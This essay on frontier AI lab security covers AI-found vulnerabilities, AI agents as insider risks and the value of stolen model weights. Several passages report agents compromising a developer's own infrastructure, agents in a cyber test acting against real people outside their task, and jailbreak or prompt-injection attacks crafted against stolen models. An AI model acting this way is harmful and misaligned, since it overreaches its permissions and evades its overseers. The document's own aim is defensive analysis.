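Validation saves the most human effort. Suppose the scans produce 1,000 reports, of which 37% are duplicates. If agents can reproduce 19.5% of the rest, engineers have about 123 confirmed flaws to deal with. Some of the 507 reports that agents could not reproduce may also describe real flaws, because a test can miss a flaw when the copied system lacks a component.

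The last stage showed that some fixes engineers had merged into the code were not yet running on every machine. An attacker can still use a flaw until the fix is running, so OpenAI added checks on the live systems. People still review important changes. These results come from OpenAI, which sells the tools, and it doesn't give the total number of flaws or say how many it planted to test whether the agents would find them.

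When AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own computing platform, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed the route.

According to Mathur, Amodei considers Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 fixed security issues typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. The count reflects a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how safe the systems are now. If the search found 90% of the flaws, about 2,000 remain, and if it found half, another 18,000 do. An "issue" could be anything from an outdated library to an open route to the weights, and engineers add new flaws whenever they write new code.

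Defenders can estimate how many flaws they have missed by adapting a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The biologists mark the fish from one catch, release them and see how many turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds 1,000 flaws in a system and a second team, searching separately, finds 800. If 400 flaws are on both lists, the first team probably found about half of the system's flaws, so there were about 2,000 in total and the two teams missed about 600. If only 80 are on both lists, the estimated total rises to 10,000 and the estimated number missed to more than 8,000. The method underestimates the number of flaws when both teams use similar models, because they tend to miss the same ones.

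A better model may also find kinds of flaw that nobody was looking for. Claw Times, a small site relaying CNBC, reports that an earlier Anthropic model found about 20 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and Mythos found nearly 300. On those figures, anyone who fixed the first 20 and assumed few remained would have missed more than 200 others.

### AI agents as insiders

A developer's AI agents hold credentials, read internal code and start jobs on its clusters. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo about AI in government, argues that this makes them insiders in the usual sense. An insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that does harm, knowingly or not, so the definition applies whether or not a model has intentions. But many of the American rules on insider threats cover only "a person", which leaves agents outside the programmes that screen and monitor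 staff.

Comparing an AI agent to a human insider is useful but incomplete. A foreign intelligence service can't bribe an AI agent or threaten its family, and the developer can test it thousands of times before giving it any access. But an agent works much faster than an employee and may follow harmful instructions it finds in a document or receives from another agent. Copies of one model also tend to share the same faults. If two employees each have an independent 1% chance of approving a dangerous change, both will approve it once in 10,000 times, whereas two copies of a model with the same error rate might both approve it nearly once in 100. A two-person rule therefore gives much less protection when both approvers are copies of the same model.

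In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the stricter requirements that followed. OpenAI now runs untrusted code in more isolated environments and continuously uses its models to attack the boundaries of those environments. It also monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as Sol during training and tests that involve tools. For models like Astra, it extends this monitoring to all other work with tools.

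Most of the other precautions are ordinary security controls, adapted to AI agents that can run continuously. Each agent needs its own identity instead of using an engineer's login. Otherwise the security team can't tell from the records whether the engineer or the agent opened a file, and can't cut off one without the other. The identity should expire when the task ends.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that looks for bugs can work with read-only access to the code, and hardly any agent needs to open the weights file. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI advises other companies to begin with read-only scans and reviews of alerts, and to leave high-impact decisions to people. However, a tightly restricted agent keeps asking for more access, and a busy engineer may start approving the requests without reading them.

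Agents should have no internet access unless someone has approved it for a particular purpose. AISI learned this after it gave agents internet access during a cyber test, to match what a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they acted against real people outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. OpenAI's new rule is that compromising one service should never be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

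Logs must be stored where the agent can't edit them, and someone has to act on them. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed warning signs in late May, before the July break-ins. Under the new procedure, engineers called to a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in that time, and 1,000 such agents take 360,000. OpenAI eventually wants systems to stop the most serious cases without waiting for a person.

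Companies also need to review the tests themselves. In a cyber test, a model is told to break into systems, so the designers have to consider what else it could reach and what it will do if the task is impossible. AISI reassessed its tests and the environments they run in before resuming most of the tests.

AI models can also be vetted, as staff are, before they are given access. OpenAI says Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before letting its most capable new models help with research that makes later models more capable. Two weeks is a short probation given how much access these models would have, though Anthropic says it may extend the wait.

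### Whether attack or defence gains more

Those who expect attackers to gain more point out that an intruder needs only one working route, while the defender has to close them all. Goldman (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* that AI finds flaws far faster than companies can patch them. A defender has to test that a patch doesn't break the service and then install it everywhere, whereas an attacker who breaks something by accident can try again. Many organisations also run old equipment that nobody can patch.

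OpenAI argues that defenders have a head start because they can give agents their source code, which outsiders usually lack, and can use frontier models months before similar open-weight models appear. Its president, Greg Brockman, also thinks AI could write far more secure code and prove mathematically that important software is free of certain flaws. But he admits that the company "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its own models, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, so its forecasts deserve some caution.

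Both arguments apply to a frontier developer, in different parts of the company. The developer is unusually well placed to repair its own code because it has the best models first and can move hundreds of engineers to the work. It has much less control over its suppliers' software, through which Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems. Early access to the best models also protects it mainly against groups that rely on public models, and less against states that have strong models of their own.

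To test whether AI helps intruders stay hidden, a range with a live security team would be better than Zero Energy, and AISI is working on ranges with active defences. It would also help to have records from real companies comparing how long a fix takes to reach every machine with how soon attackers exploit the flaw, and to repeat the trial by Aguirre and colleagues with models from late 2026.

It is unclear whether AI models will ever run out of flaws to find. Alex Stamos, the security chief who reviewed Cathedral's findings, describes two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Models may now be just past human ability, with a huge but finite pool of flaws to find and repair, or each new model may reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. A developer could test this by repairing everything one model finds, then giving the repaired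 code to the next model with no other changes. If the second search finds few serious flaws, continuous repair may eventually favour the defence. If it finds hundreds, the developer should assume that intruders will get in, and spend more on egress limits, separate networks and other measures that still work after a breach.

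## What a thief would gain

How much a developer should spend on security depends on what a thief could do with what they stole. Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model, can run it without its safeguards and search it for weaknesses, and may learn how the developer built it. The thief needs other resources to use any of this, above all computing power, and each gain is temporary.

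| What the thief gains | What else he needs | When the gain ends |
|---|---|---|
| A model without safeguards | A few servers for small-scale use, a data centre for large-scale use | When anyone can download an equally good model |
| Savings on training | Chips to run the model and engineers to adapt it | When newer models overtake it |
| Knowledge of how the developer built it | Enough chips, data and engineers to train another model | When others discover or publish the methods |
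| Knowledge of its weaknesses | A few servers and skilled testers | When the developer fixes the weaknesses or retires the model |

### Chips to run a model and chips to train one

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Suppose one copy of a stolen model needs 16 AI chips, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. Running it for a month would cost about $35,000, which a criminal gang could afford and an amateur probably couldn't. One copy would be enough to help a gang attack companies. It would also be enough for a group that wanted a biological weapon, but the group would still need a laboratory and people who could work in it.

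A foreign developer that wants to match the American companies needs many more chips than it has. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Transformer reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies, and that Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. If 200,000 chips could finish a training run in three months, 16,000 would take more than three years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

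However, those 16,000 chips could run 1,000 copies of a stolen model, at 16 chips a copy. The shortage therefore makes stolen weights more valuable to a Chinese developer, because they let it skip training, for which it has too few chips. It would still have too few to serve hundreds of millions of users. Liang's figures also cover only one company's supply of one chip. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that it smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

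A thief who steals a model's weights saves more than the price of one training run. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final run for its V3 model, but that figure excluded earlier research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. The thief gets the benefit of those experiments in the finished weights, but to build the next model would have to run new ones or steal the developer's experimental records.

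### Searching for weaknesses in private

An outsider looking for a jailbreak has to send prompts to the developer's servers, where someone may notice and close the account. A thief with the weights can try millions of prompts on his own machines. He can also calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the answer, which makes the search much faster.

A thief gains little from jailbreaks for his own use, since he can already strip the safeguards from his copy of the model. They are more useful against other people who rely on the model. For example, he could work out what text on a web page would make a company's AI agent send him its files, and the company would have no warning. Some of these attacks would fail because developers also use separate filters that the thief may not have stolen. There is little public evidence on how much such attacks would be worth to a thief.

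### Stealing a model or waiting for a free one

A thief could avoid the risk of getting caught by waiting for an open-weight model of the same quality. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many test scores. The average gap was eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

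Suppose a thief copies a model on the day of its release, and open models keep improving at a steady rate. If open models are four months behind, the thief starts with a four-month advantage over anyone using the best one, and that advantage shrinks steadily until it disappears four months later. If they are 12 months behind, the advantage starts larger and takes a year to disappear.

| Months since the theft | Advantage if open models are 4 months behind | Advantage if they are 12 months behind |
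|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 4 | None | 8 months |
| 8 | None | 4 months |
| 12 | None | None |

The total advantage over the whole period is half the square of the lag, which is 8 for a lag of four months (½ × 4²) and 72 for a lag of 12 months (½ × 12²). Tripling the lag therefore makes the theft nine times as valuable, provided that an advantage twice as large is twice as useful.

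If an egress limit delays the thief by four months, he gains nothing when open models are four months behind. When they are 12 months behind, he still gains ½ × 8², or 32, which is 44% of what he would have gained without the delay.

The gap may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. A gap of eight months would make the theft four times as valuable as a gap of four. The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities, towards the upper end of the range that the UK's AI Security Institute had found. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest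 closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, seems to have narrowed the gap. According to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic warned in September that the model rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking.

The lag could also grow. Most of the leading open models come from a few companies that can stop publishing them at any time. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has moved towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered. If two or three of these companies stopped publishing open models, a theft that would be worth little today might be worth a great deal.

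### Unreleased models and models that do research

Epoch AI's four-month figure applies to models that the public can already use. A thief who takes a model three months before its release starts seven months ahead of the open models instead of four. This about triples the total advantage, from ½ × 4², or 8, to ½ × 7², or 24.5. Stealing may also be the only way to get such a model, because nobody outside the company can buy access to it.

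A model that can do AI research may be worth even more. Most of a stolen model's value disappears once an equally good one is free, but a developer that had used the stolen one for research would keep whatever it had discovered. If the model helped the developer's staff do eight months' work in four, they would be four months further ahead than without it. Their rivals could get the same help from an open model, but they would start later.

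Computing power limits this gain too. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run an automated research assistant in 2026 using about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. Even if DeepSeek stole the assistant and stopped all its other work, it could run only about an eighth as much research. A well-equipped rival in the United States, or a state that took over its country's chips, could gain much more from the same theft.

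### Copying the answers instead

Distillation lets a rival gain some of a model's abilities without a break-in. Developers commonly use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but most of the leading American companies forbid others to distill their models.

The American companies say that Chinese developers depend on distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also claimed that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint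 advisory. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's later counts, which cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages make them easier to compare.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, 2026 | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
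| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If the counts are right, the companies went to a lot of trouble to get this data, so they presumably found it useful. But the counts don't show how much the data improved their models. Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its engineers. The accusers also have interests at stake, and Anthropic uses the accusation to argue for tighter chip export controls.

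Epoch AI estimates that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, might let a developer come close to the frontier with several times less computing power. This is the best independent estimate, though Epoch AI describes its evidence as patchy. It doubts that the reduction is tenfold, whereas Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. When researchers trained smaller models on the answers of DeepSeek's R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The training took about four billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other work, and they still need a great deal of trial-and-error training of their own.

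Amodei's view is similar. In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but can't make them equal. Together these estimates suggest that distillation partly explains why Chinese models are so close, but they don't establish that the models would be far behind without it.

Better evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on Claude's answers may soon be available. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If Chinese developers do depend on Claude, their next models should fall further behind. They could still use data they had already collected or turn to other American models, so a small change in the lag wouldn't be conclusive. Stolen weights would give them in full what distillation gives them only in part,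 and Anthropic couldn't cut off their access.

### What stolen ideas are worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues liken having the weights to being able to use one frontier model, and having the insights to being able to build frontier models. Their example is training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

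How much an insight helps depends on how many chips the thief has. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, as they did from 2012 to 2023, a year's worth of insights lets each chip do the work of about 2.8 chips (2^(12/8)). A developer that had 16,000 chips and stole a year's worth of insights could train as if it had about 45,000. To train as if it had Liang's 200,000, it would have to steal about 29 months' worth, far more than the six to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American developers lead.

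The eight-month figure describes past progress, and the pace may have changed since. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, drawing on a paper from November 2025, still put the gain from algorithms at about threefold a year, which is almost the same rate. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests a faster pace, though it measured performance, not efficiency. If the computing power needed now halves every four months, a year's worth of insights would make 16,000 chips equivalent to 128,000, which is still too few but close enough to be a concern.

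The thief would probably get less than these sums imply. Some of the most important innovations, including the transformer, help more as training runs get larger, so they are worth less to a company that can't afford large runs. Others soon become common knowledge. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases, knowing that something worked encouraged others to work out how. The most valuable thing to steal may therefore be a method that nobody outside the company suspects, or records of failed experiments, which rivals can't infer from a finished model.

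### When the discovery is the asset

A model's output can also be worth stealing in itself. The NSA's warning of 2 December 2026 concerned discoveries of this kind. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic had published a theoretical result on encryption that week, but an American official, who would not name the companies, said the warning concerned a different result.

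Officials played down the immediate danger, but nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how serious the weaknesses are. A thief might need a quantum computer to exploit them, or only an ordinary one.

If a weakness of this kind is practical, it differs from anything else a thief could take from a developer. A description of it might fill only a few pages, so an egress limit would not stop a thief from sending it out. Better models don't make it obsolete, and it stays useful until every system that relies on the affected encryption has changed. Even then, intelligence agencies could use it to read old messages, because they already store encrypted data that they hope to decrypt later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could steal such a discovery from the company that made it.

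A developer therefore has to protect the reports and logs where its models record the weaknesses they find. These records may be on ordinary office systems. The developer also has to protect the model that found a weakness, because a thief who ran a stolen copy and knew roughly where to look might find the same one.
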